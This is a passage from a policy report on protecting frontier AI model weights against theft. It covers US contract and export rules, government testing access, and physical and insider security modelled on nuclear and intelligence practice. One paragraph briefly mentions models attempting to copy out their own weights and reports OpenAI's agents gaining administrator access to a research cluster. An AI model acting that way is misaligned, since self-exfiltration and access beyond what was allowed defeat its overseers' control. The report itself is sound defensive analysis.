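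Once the framework exists, the Secretary must write it into the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook for Pentagon contracts, or take similar action. The duties would then bind every company whose contract with the Pentagon involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting the AI. These include cloud companies, which SB 53 does not cover if they have not trained a frontier model themselves. Section 1513 has no penalty of its own, but a contractor that breaks its contract can lose the work, and one that falsely claims to comply can be sued for fraud under the False Claims Act.

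Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development. Contractors will probably rely on this clause when they object to expensive measures. Where feasible, the framework must build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to show that they protect sensitive information.

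The section sets no deadline for finishing the framework. It required only a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The paper also notes that finalising CMMC itself took from the defence act for fiscal 2020 until autumn 2025. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework or the contract rules that would follow from it.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, the scheme that the framework is supposed to extend. That phase had been due to start on 10 November. Singsit (2026), in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, attributes the suspension to concern about the burden on small contractors. The first phase, in which companies assess themselves, continues (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026).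 A task force collected comments from industry over the summer and in October outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

The reason for the suspension hardly applies to frontier AI developers, who can afford an assessment that a machine shop with twenty employees may struggle to pay for. Section 1513 would let the Pentagon proceed without CMMC, because it requires the use of existing schemes only as far as feasible.

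Two other sections of the same act support this work. Section 1512 ordered a security policy for the Pentagon's use of AI and a report on it by 31 August 2026. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The NSA collects electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Section 6601 is unusual in naming the attackers governments fear most, but developers are not required to follow the guidance.

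### Who falls outside a contract rule

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run frontier AI on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its Claude models. A developer that loses or refuses Pentagon contracts could avoid the security duties even if its models were the most attractive to steal. The duties apply to systems the Pentagon has acquired, so they may not cover an unreleased successor in the same company's training cluster.

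Several proposals would at least require contractors to report theft. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes one from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights, confirm every 90 days that this information is still accurate, and report the theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have seven days to report other material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model.

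An earlier Senate bill from Gillibrand, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, defines a reportable incident more broadly. It includes credible evidence of an attempted theft, and any attempt by a model to copy its own weights out or break into the systems that hold them. That provision looks well judged after OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in July. Reports of failed attempts are also valuable, because an agency that receives them from several developers can recognise a campaign that each developer would take for an isolated event.

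Lawmakers have been more cautious about requiring protection. The Banks–Gillibrand bill offers contractors only voluntary guidance on security. Representative Ronny Jackson proposed similar guidance on vetting, monitoring and access controls in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which states that no contractor would have to adopt any of it.

### The withdrawn diffusion rule

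The most detailed American rule on model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, never took full effect. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025. It was an export control, a rule on what companies may send abroad, and it treated model weights as a controlled technology for the first time.

Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Close allies were largely exempt, and the Commerce Department would normally have refused licences for other destinations. The rule did not control published weights or the weights of closed models weaker than the best published model. The EU's Code adopted a similar exemption six months later. Export control law carries far heavier penalties than SB 53, including up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

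The rule also covered data centres. Their operators could apply for a trusted status that would let them import large numbers of advanced AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they had to meet conditions on cyber security, physical security, staff and suppliers. The cyber security benchmark was FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An operator with the broadest status could place no more than seven per cent of its total AI computing power in any one country outside the group of allies.

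This approach would have suited a data centre in Abu Dhabi better than an American infrastructure designation does, because the operator would have accepted the conditions in exchange for something it wanted. The Commerce Department could also have withdrawn the status if the operator broke them. But FedRAMP High is a general cloud standard and was not designed to address the theft of a two-terabyte model by a foreign state. The rule also did not cover the weakest American sites, since storing weights in the United States is not an export.

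The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Those objections concern the chip limits and the ranking of countries, so a future rule could reuse the definition of controlled weights and the security conditions without the rest.

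### Early access for the US government

The government's main policy on new frontier models concerns testing them before release. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the NSA then decides which are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

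Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk and intellectual property. The order does not mention weights, so a developer could offer access through its own interface without handing over the weights.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This precedent may make developers feel less free to decline.

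Senator Mark Warner's bill S.5061, introduced in the U.S. Senate as the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, including the weights and the software needed to run them. The bill defines a frontier model by its ability to perform tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health and safety, and a new board at NIST would develop tests for that ability. Developers would also have to enter their models in a public register.

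A developer that failed to give access would have seven days to withdraw the model and comply. After that, it would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the NSA's security guidance. The fine would therefore depend partly on how quickly the agency worked. A developer that had already published its weights could not withdraw them.

The NSA could not block a release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the bill does not require developers to fix what the tests find or specify what happens if 21 days are not enough. The firm thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends, but the bill's ideas may return in 2027. An earlier bill with similar ideas would have made developers hand over weights, code and training data to the Department of Energy's testing programme on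 request, according to Biometric Update.

S.5061 offers developers more help than duties in protecting weights. The board would recommend cyber security measures and ways to assess risks from employees, but its recommendations would not be binding. The NSA would run a pilot programme of at least three years to share intelligence about foreign threats with companies that supply AI to the government, and these companies would be protected from lawsuits over the information they shared.

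### Whether a government copy adds a place to protect

If the NSA receives the weights, there is one more copy to steal. The agency has long experience of guarding secrets and may well protect its copy better than the developer does, but a second copy can only add to the total risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that thieves have a 10 per cent chance of getting a model from its developer in a given year and a 2 per cent chance of getting it from the agency, and that the two are independent. The chance that they get it from at least one of them is:

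1 − (0.90 × 0.98) = 0.118

The agency's copy raises the risk from 10 per cent to 11.8 per cent, which may be acceptable in exchange for finding a dangerous flaw before release. Concentration is a larger worry, because if five developers submitted their models to the same centre, one break-in could expose all five developers' models. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about Executive Order 14409, because a federal system holding sensitive details about models would attract attackers. Insiders have also taken secrets from the NSA, most famously the contractor Edward Snowden in 2013.

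S.5061 would give still more groups access to models before release, by creating a test-bed where infrastructure operators, their software suppliers, outside researchers and other federal agencies could try them. The bill calls for a "secure environment" but does not specify whether testers could only query a model or could also access its files. It also does not require the NSA to delete the weights when testing ends. The executive order at least lists the subjects its protection terms must cover.

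Testers have good reasons to want the weights. With the weights, they can measure how easily a thief could strip out a model's safeguards, which is hard to do through an interface that the developer controls. They can also use classified test questions without showing them to the developer. But neither reason requires a permanent copy in a government building. Officials could run most tests on the developer's machines and the classified ones on a sealed computer at the developer's site. The bill may allow this, because it requires "access" to the weights and does not mention a transfer. If the agency did need its own copy, Congress could require it to register the copy, limit access to it and delete it by a fixed date.

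### Publishing details of the sites

Warner introduced S.5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, on the same day as S.5061. It would make it easier to learn how large data centres work. Sites that draw 25 megawatts or more would have to report their sources and monthly use of water and electricity, the types and capacity of their backup power, and the amount of fuel they store. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports every year. Operators that knowingly failed to report could owe up to $100,000 a day, and confidentiality agreements could not prevent the disclosures.

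Warner's office (2026) says that communities need this information to plan for the sites. Residents who share a water supply or a grid with a data centre have a strong claim to it. Disclosing it mainly raises the risk of outages, because a list of backup systems and fuel stocks is more useful to a saboteur than to someone who wants to copy model weights.

The bill addresses the problem only for government work. It exempts data centres that the government owns and runs for its own use, and it would let the White House budget office grant national security exemptions to sites that serve both the government and other customers. Many commercial cloud sites would qualify. A site that a developer used only to train its next model would not, even though a long interruption there could do more strategic damage than one at an ordinary cloud site. Congress could fix this by giving the full reports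 to regulators and local officials and, for the most sensitive sites, publishing only the water and energy totals.

### Outcomes, policies and attackers

In the table, a rule sets an outcome if it requires someone to reach a level of protection, even a vaguely described one. The nuclear design basis threat specifies how strong an attacker to defend against, but no binding duty in force for model weights does.

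| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Sets an outcome? | Requires a published policy? | Names an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Yes, "adequate" protection | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, an acceptable level of risk from theft | At most a summary | The developer chooses, but must include insiders and non-state outsiders |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No | Yes, and the developer must follow it | Only people inside or outside the company |
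| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | No | Yes, much as in California | Much as in California |
| Section 1513 | Enacted, but its duties await contract rules | Yes, similar to national security systems at the top level | No | Cyber attackers, with no stated strength |
| Section 6601 | Enacted, guidance only | No | No | Yes, nation-states |
| Diffusion rule | Withdrawn May 2025 | Yes, set security standards for trusted sites abroad | No | No, it sorted countries |
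| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary for developers | Only "appropriate" terms for the government's access | No | No |
| S.5061 | Proposed | Only a "secure environment" for testing | No, only registration of models | Foreign adversaries, for sharing intelligence only |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed | No, reports only | No | No |

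## Physical protection of the site

American nuclear sites have worked on keeping intruders out since the 1940s. Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, built its first perimeter with sensors in 1949. Engineers still judge such a site by comparing how long an intruder needs to succeed with how long the guards need to stop them.

### Detect, delay, respond

Sensors or people detect an intruder, barriers delay him, and guards respond. The guards must reach the target before he has finished. Sandia (2024) counts only the delay after detection, so a wall he climbs before anyone notices him gives the guards no extra time. CISA similarly advised chemical plants to delay an attack long enough for an appropriate response.

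An alarm counts as detection only after an operator has looked at the camera picture and decided whether a person or a deer set off the sensor. False alarms make operators slower to believe a real one, as happened during the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 uranium site in Tennessee.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that guards need 300 seconds from the alarm to reach the target, including the operator's check. An intruder needs 90 seconds to get through the outer barrier and 240 to get through the inner one. These figures leave out the time spent walking between the barriers.

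- If a sensor at the fence detects him before he starts on the outer barrier, the remaining delay is 90 + 240 = 330 seconds. The guards arrive with 30 seconds to spare.
- If the first working sensor is behind the outer barrier, the remaining delay is 240 seconds. The guards arrive a minute too late.

Both cases have the same barriers and guards and differ only in the position of the sensor. The critical detection point is the last moment at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to stop the intruder. Here it comes 30 seconds after he starts to breach the outer barrier. An alarm from a sensor beyond that point comes too late for the guards to stop him, though it may help police identify him.

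*Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a way to score a whole site's protection against intruders. Experts divide an attack into steps. For each step, they rate the chances that the defenders will detect the attacker, assess the alarm correctly, arrive in time and win. The step's score is the lowest of these four ratings, because the defenders must succeed at all four. The site's score is that of its highest-scoring step, because the defenders only need to stop the attacker once. The module warns that numerical scores can look more accurate than the data behind them.

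For employees who steal without violence, the experts rate only detection and assessment, because these employees will usually stop when someone confronts them. In the module's example, a site's score against such an employee rose from low to very high without more guards or thicker walls. The site instead required two people for any work in the storeroom, put a badge-controlled gate at the entrance and had a separate team carry samples out.

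### The rule for nuclear plants

The timing rule is legally binding at American reactors. *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.55, eCFR) requires owners to be able at all times to "detect, assess, interdict, and neutralize" attackers up to the strength of the design basis threat.

The regulation requires a plant to have layers of protection. A fence or similar barrier surrounds the protected area, and a clear strip called an isolation zone runs beside it. Sensors there must detect an intruder before he gets through the barrier, and cameras must record what happened before and after each alarm. Equipment whose loss could cause a serious accident must be kept in vital areas, which an intruder can reach only by passing at least two barriers.

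Two alarm stations monitor the sensors, and the owner must design them so that no single act can disable both. An operator in one station cannot switch off a sensor at these boundaries without the agreement of the operator in the other. At least ten armed responders must be inside the protected area at all times, with no duties that could interfere with their response.

Guards search people and vehicles entering a reactor site for weapons, explosives and other tools of sabotage. The searches are not meant to catch anything being taken out, which makes sense for a reactor but would be a serious omission at a site that stores model weights.

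Any plant that uses fuel containing plutonium must take extra measures against theft. It must record a storage place for each unused fuel assembly and lock or disable the lifting equipment between authorised moves. Anyone who needs access to the controls must work in sight of a second person. A developer could similarly disable bulk export of its weights until two people approve a transfer. These theft rules have never applied to an actual plant, so there is no record of how well they work.

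The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal from June, would drop the isolation zone, the minimum of ten responders and much of the other detail in the current rules, and let owners choose how to meet performance criteria. The NRC argues that modern sensors have made isolation zones unnecessary at some sites. Owners could also rely on police or other armed responders from outside, but would need the Commission's approval to rely on them entirely. The NRC estimates that the changes would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

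The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, opposes the plan. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), its nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, argues that other duties could delay local police, who also lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. The timing rule supports at least his first point. If police in the illustration needed 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, the owner would have to add 570 seconds of delay to the 330 already there. A separate rule for advanced reactors, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, requires sites that depend on outside responders to provide enough delay for them to arrive.

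The NRC extended the comment period in July. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same executive order. The NRC does not appear to have finalised the security rule by early December.

Performance criteria would suit AI data centres better than a fixed number of guards, because the centres vary so much in layout and contents. But a regulator that drops the detailed rules has to measure for itself whether guards can arrive soon enough. Otherwise it has to rely on what the operator tells it.

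### Metcalf and the grid standard

In April 2013, gunmen outside the fence of the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, fired on its equipment. They disabled 17 transformers and caused more than $15 million of damage, and nobody has been charged. The local utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took almost four weeks.

In March 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) 90 days to write a physical security standard. NERC shortened its usual comment and voting periods to meet the deadline, according to FERC (2014). The resulting standard, CIP-014, applies only to the most important sites. NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2024), a draft of a later version, describes them as facilities whose loss could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures across the grid.

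SecureIDNews' *New standards to increase physical security of critical power grid* counts six requirements, which in outline are:

1. The owner assesses which substations and control centres are critical.
2. An unaffiliated outsider checks that assessment.
3. The owner notifies the operator of any critical control centre that belongs to another company.
4. The company responsible for each site evaluates the threats to it and its weaknesses.
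5. The company writes and carries out a security plan to deter, detect, delay, assess, communicate and respond.
6. A second outside review covers the evaluation and the plan.

Outside reviewers must protect what they learn, and NERC requires companies to have procedures for the sensitive information they share with reviewers. A company can reject a reviewer's advice if it records its reasons. The standard does not set a minimum number of guards or specify how strong an attacker a site must withstand, so two companies can meet it with very different defences.

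Officials are still concerned about the same weaknesses. Mejia reports in *Physical Security* that threat evaluations and security plans are a focus of compliance monitoring in 2026 because theft, gunfire damage, vandalism and tampering continue. NERC's draft *CIP-014-4* (June 2025) would require owners to identify their critical substations at least every 36 months.

The first outside check would be valuable for AI, because a developer has reasons to overlook a small site that holds a full copy of a model. Three years between checks would be too long, since a developer can copy weights to a new site in an afternoon. The Metcalf attack also showed the risk to equipment in the open. A data centre's transformers, generators and cooling units usually stand outside the building, and the American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have already attacked such equipment with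 homemade explosives.

### Rooms for classified information

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), from 2010, sets the American standard for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The directive and its technical specifications cover walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing. Visitors normally leave their phones outside. A government official has to accredit the room before anyone can use it.

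The timing rule applies here too. Federal rules for top-secret papers kept in an open storage area require someone to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the surrounding site has other layers of protection, and within five minutes if it does not.

ICD 705 also covers eavesdropping on the signals that electronics leak, which fences and guards cannot prevent. Electronics give off faint radio signals, and their power draw varies slightly with the data they are processing. An eavesdropper who picks up these signals may be able to infer the data. The US government calls both this problem and the defences against it TEMPEST. A specialist examines each room and decides what it needs, based on how sensitive the information is, where the building stands and how much of the surrounding space the government controls. Countermeasures include distance, shielding, filters on power lines and keeping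 cables that carry unencrypted secrets away from other wiring.

AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such leaks, according to IAPS, and its secret designs make it hard for independent researchers to check. Stealing two terabytes of weights through leaked signals would be slow, and the file's size also helps greatly against other kinds of theft. But a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the encryption key, which may be just 32 bytes long.

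Building an entire AI data centre to the standard of a SCIF would be very expensive, and much of the money would protect machines that never hold a key. A developer could instead apply the standard to the room where it manages keys and to small sites with complete copies, such as a government tester's server. On a large campus, distance also helps protect the servers, because signals weaken as they travel and a stranger may be unable to get within half a kilometre, but this protection is lost if a competitor rents the next hall.

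### What commercial data centres do

Commercial operators already use many of these measures. The United Kingdom's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, and the National Cyber Security Centre publish joint guidance for data centre owners. The guidance recommends layers of protection from the edge of the site to the individual rack. It also recommends separate access control, cameras and searches on entry and exit for the "meet-me room", where telecommunications companies connect their cables to the building.

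The large cloud companies describe similar arrangements. Google lists six layers of security, from the boundary fence to the room where it destroys disks, and says that fewer than one per cent of its employees ever enter a data centre. Metal cages separate customers' machines in shared buildings. Microsoft screens people with metal detectors when they enter and leave the server floor. The exit screening gives better protection against drive theft than the reactor rule requires.

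Disks removed from service need as much care as working ones, because a failed drive that held a checkpoint may still contain readable weights. AI data centres replace parts constantly because their hardware fails often. Operators generally wipe or shred old disks, often following NIST guidance, and some do not let a disk leave the site intact. Encryption reduces the risk if the key was never on the same drive.

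Commercial sites are weakest in their response to intruders. Guards at American data centres are usually unarmed and call the police. Operators do not publish how long their doors would hold or how quickly anyone would come, so customers cannot tell whether the barriers would delay an intruder until help arrived. The American Security Project cites a survey in which 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024.

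| | Nuclear reactor | Critical substation | SCIF | Commercial data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger in the rules | Sabotage | Sabotage | Theft of information | Outages and loss of customers' data |
| Usual responders | Armed guards on site | Police | Guards or police, within a set time | Unarmed guards, then police |
| Searches on leaving | Not required by the search rules | Not required | Possible | At some operators |
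| Leaking signals | Not covered | Not covered | A specialist reviews each room | Rarely mentioned in public |
| Outside approval of the plan | Regulator | Independent reviewer, whose advice is not binding | Accrediting official | None required by physical security law |

### Theft without crossing the fence

Guards and barriers cannot stop a thief who steals model weights over the network. Only a few of RAND's nine categories of attack involve anyone visiting the site. This is the main limit on how far AI developers can copy nuclear security practice. A developer that spent its whole security budget on physical protection would leave the most likely routes of attack open.

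The timing rule still works for network theft. The delay is the time the transfer takes, and the response is the time staff need to notice it and cut the connection. The alarm has to come early in the transfer for the same reason it has to come at the fence in a physical break-in.

Physical protection also supports the other defences. Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to bypass software controls that would stop a remote attacker, or attach equipment that lets others in later. IAPS warns of tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation. A strict limit on network traffic gives a thief more reason to use a portable drive, so an operator that limits traffic should also check the other ways the weights could be taken out.

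### Counting copies

Nuclear sites have a second defence against theft, in case the first fails without anyone noticing. ORNL divides it into material control, which governs where material is and how people use it, and material accounting, which keeps a complete and timely record of how much there is. At regular intervals, staff compare the record with a physical count:

inventory difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

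Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 15. According to its records, it should have 105 kilograms. If staff find only 104.8, measurement error may explain the 0.2-kilogram difference, but the plant has to consider theft.

This formula cannot detect the theft of a copy, because the developer still has all its copies, so the inventory difference is zero. The register in the EU's Code of Practice has the same limit, since it lists only the copies the developer knows about.

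Accounting does work for the objects that carry the data. An operator can give every drive and server a serial number, record its location and investigate when one is missing. Because copying a file requires reading it, the operator can also compare the volume of data that left its storage with the volume of authorised transfers. An unexplained difference of two terabytes would suggest theft, much as missing uranium would, provided that the thief had not altered the logs.

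Material control is easier to apply to model weights than material accounting is, because locked storage, recorded locations and the presence of a second person do not depend on the material being gone after a theft.

### Size, speed and contractors

AI data centres are much larger than the vaults and reactor buildings for which regulators designed these rules. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports an estimate that the Indiana site Amazon built for Anthropic uses 751 megawatts and has the computing power of about 471,000 high-end processors. While such a site runs a model, servers throughout several buildings may hold copies of the weights. Most of the floor space could therefore qualify as a vital area, whereas a reactor's vital areas take up only a small part of the site. An operator that treats everything as vital will find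 the restrictions hard to enforce.

One solution is to keep the complete, unencrypted weights in as few halls as possible and give those halls the strictest protection. The rest of the campus would then serve as an outer layer of security.

Developers compete to open sites quickly, which causes other problems. IAPS says that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some measures cannot be added later at all. Part of a campus also often starts operating while construction continues next door, so hundreds or thousands of building workers may be near running servers.

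ICD 705 is a better model than nuclear practice for protecting a data centre during construction, because it requires a construction security plan that includes control of workers and materials. The NRC currently requires owners of a new reactor to start the full programme for deciding who may enter unescorted before fuel reaches the protected area. Its proposal would let them wait until they load fuel into the reactor. The NRC argues that the risk from unused fuel begins to rise only when loading starts. In a data centre, the risk begins much earlier, because someone could plant a device in a wall or a cable duct long before the first weights arrive.

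Contractors will still need access after the site opens. Under the reactor rule, visitors who lack clearance for unescorted access may work inside with an escort who has a general understanding of the work. The same condition should apply at sites that hold model weights, because a guard who knows nothing about servers cannot tell whether a technician is replacing a failed drive or taking a good one. But qualified escorts are expensive, and a site with daily failures would need many of them. An operator may find it cheaper to vet its regular technicians and escort only the others.

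Shared ownership complicates the response. At a site with as many owners as Abilene, the contracts should specify who watches each alarm, who can order a search and who can stop a truck at the gate. If a guard has to call three companies before acting, the calls add to the response time.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landed near a third in Bahrain (*Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, Associated Press report in Fortune, 2026). Help Net Security attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a drone that had been shot down.

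The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to equipment, and Brookings adds that fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged". An Iranian news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to learn how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. About a month later, Iran named more American technology companies as possible targets and threatened the Stargate site in the Emirates, but did not strike it.

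Kahn notes that the usual fences, access controls and cameras guard against a person on the ground. They barely delay a drone, and no guard can respond in time. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, suggested that data centres in the region might need missile defence. A private company cannot provide that by itself. Brookings lists other measures, such as reinforced or underground buildings and jamming, but warns that they are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. Attackers can also target the power supply or the cooling rather than the servers.

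The strikes therefore support dividing responsibility between state and owner, as nuclear regulators do. A data centre's owner would keep backup equipment far enough apart that one explosion cannot destroy it all, and be able to move computing work elsewhere. Distance gives only limited protection, since Iran hit two sites in the same country on the same day.

There is no public evidence that anyone used the strikes to steal data, but a damaged building is easier to steal from. Firefighters and repair crews have to get in quickly, alarms may have no power, and workers haul away truckloads of broken servers. Operators also create new copies of models when they rush to move them to another region. A developer can prepare by storing its encryption keys at a different site and deciding in advance who will guard and destroy the damaged drives.

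## Vetting and monitoring people with access

Fences and guards do little to stop people with valid badges, and some of the engineers, technicians and contractors who carry them can reach whatever the fence protects. American regulators have several programmes for deciding whom to trust with that access and for noticing when they have trusted the wrong person. The programmes share most of their steps, from the first background check to the withdrawal of the badge, but differ in how far they intrude on people's lives and how much the government helps the employer.

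### Nuclear power plants

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, 10 CFR 73.56, requires a nuclear plant's owner to have high assurance that everyone who may enter the plant's protected area without an escort is trustworthy and reliable. The same requirement covers people who could affect the plant's safety or security by computer, even if they never visit.

An applicant first consents to a background investigation. The owner confirms the applicant's identity, contacts recent employers, checks credit records and speaks to people who know the applicant. The FBI checks the applicant's fingerprints against criminal records. A psychologist or psychiatrist assesses the results of a standard written test and sometimes interviews the applicant. A reviewing official, who has passed the same screening, then decides whether to grant access. People need further permission to enter vital areas. Managers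 keep a list of who may enter each one and must reapprove it at least every 31 days.

Staff then face random drug and alcohol tests under a related rule, and a supervisor reviews each person every year. The owner repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for people in certain sensitive jobs. Staff learn to recognise worrying behaviour in colleagues and must report it, along with their own arrests. Someone who loses access can see the reasons and ask for an impartial review. Plant owners share records, so each can see whether another plant has rejected an applicant.

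### Nuclear weapons work

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program (10 CFR 712) covers people who work with nuclear weapons or large amounts of bomb material. It also covers some people only because they know the weaknesses in how the department protects its shipments.

Candidates need a Q clearance, the department's equivalent of top secret, before they can join. A supervisor, medical staff, a manager and a security specialist then each review the candidate, and a certifying official decides. The whole process repeats every year. Members take random drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months and must report concerns about themselves and their colleagues.

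The programme's removal rule is its most useful feature for AI developers. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone has become unreliable must take that person off the work immediately and give written reasons within 24 hours. Because removal is a precaution and not a finding against the person, supervisors can act on a suspicion more easily. A formal decision comes later, and the person can challenge it.

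### Classified work at private companies

Companies that hold classified information follow 32 CFR 117. The government investigates their employees and decides whether to clear them, and the company then gives each cleared employee only the information that the job requires. The government uses computers to keep checking cleared people's records for new arrests, debts and other warning signs.

The company must also appoint a senior official to run an insider-threat programme, which combines information from separate departments, such as disciplinary records and unusual download patterns. Cleared staff need insider-threat training before they see classified material and every year afterwards, and they must report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts. The company must report adverse information about cleared staff to the government and suspected espionage to the FBI. If the government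 suspends someone's clearance, the company must cut off that person's access to classified information.

### The electric grid

The grid standard CIP-004 requires much less. For important control systems, a power company must confirm each person's identity, check seven years of criminal history and repeat the check every seven years. The company decides which results are acceptable. Staff need security training before they get access and at least every 15 months afterwards.

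CIP-004 sets strict deadlines for reviewing and revoking access. Every quarter, the company must confirm that everyone with active access is authorised to have it. It must end a dismissed employee's physical and remote access within 24 hours. If an employee changes roles and the company decides they no longer need their access, it must revoke that access by the end of the next day. An AI developer could adopt these deadlines without government help, and they would limit the damage from resentful former staff.

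| Programme | Who decides | Psychological assessment | Repeated checks | Foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | The plant's owner | Yes | Every three or five years | Can qualify |
| Human Reliability Program | The Energy Department | Yes | Every year | Excluded in practice by the clearance |
| Cleared contractors | The government | Only if a concern arises | Continuous record checks | Excluded, with rare and limited exceptions |
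| Grid control systems | The power company | No | Every seven years | Can qualify |

### Two people for one action

All four programmes can misjudge someone. A two-person rule limits what that person can do alone by requiring two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. Each must understand the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Separation of duties divides a process among several people. For example, the engineer who requests a copy of the weights cannot approve the request, and neither the engineer nor the approver can edit the log that records it.

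A made-up example shows how much these rules can help. Suppose that each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding to steal the weights in a given year, independently of everyone else. The chance that a developer has at least one person both willing and able to do it is:

500 people who can each act alone: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

50 people who can each act alone: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

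If those 50 people must act in pairs, the developer is in danger only if at least two of them are willing to steal, and the chance of that is about 0.1 per cent.

A rule that requires a second person's approval can fail because people's decisions to steal are not independent. A thief may recruit a colleague, and a foreign intelligence service may approach several employees at once. The rule also fails if the second person approves requests without reading them, which is likely when dozens arrive each day. It therefore suits rare actions, such as exporting a full copy of the weights, better than the routine work of a research team.

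The National Security Agency introduced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden took classified documents from the agency. Anthropic said in May 2025 that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, though it did not involve model weights. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The job gave him lawful access to confidential documents about the company's chips, networks and software.

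According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at trial showed that the engineer took more than two thousand pages between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. During the same period, he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and starting another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

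The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* from February 2025, which sets out the prosecutors' allegations, describes security measures at Google that included badge readers, cameras, file transfer logs and a system that monitored data leaving the network. Google also limited sensitive documents to staff whose jobs required them, including Ding. He allegedly copied the documents' contents into new files before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

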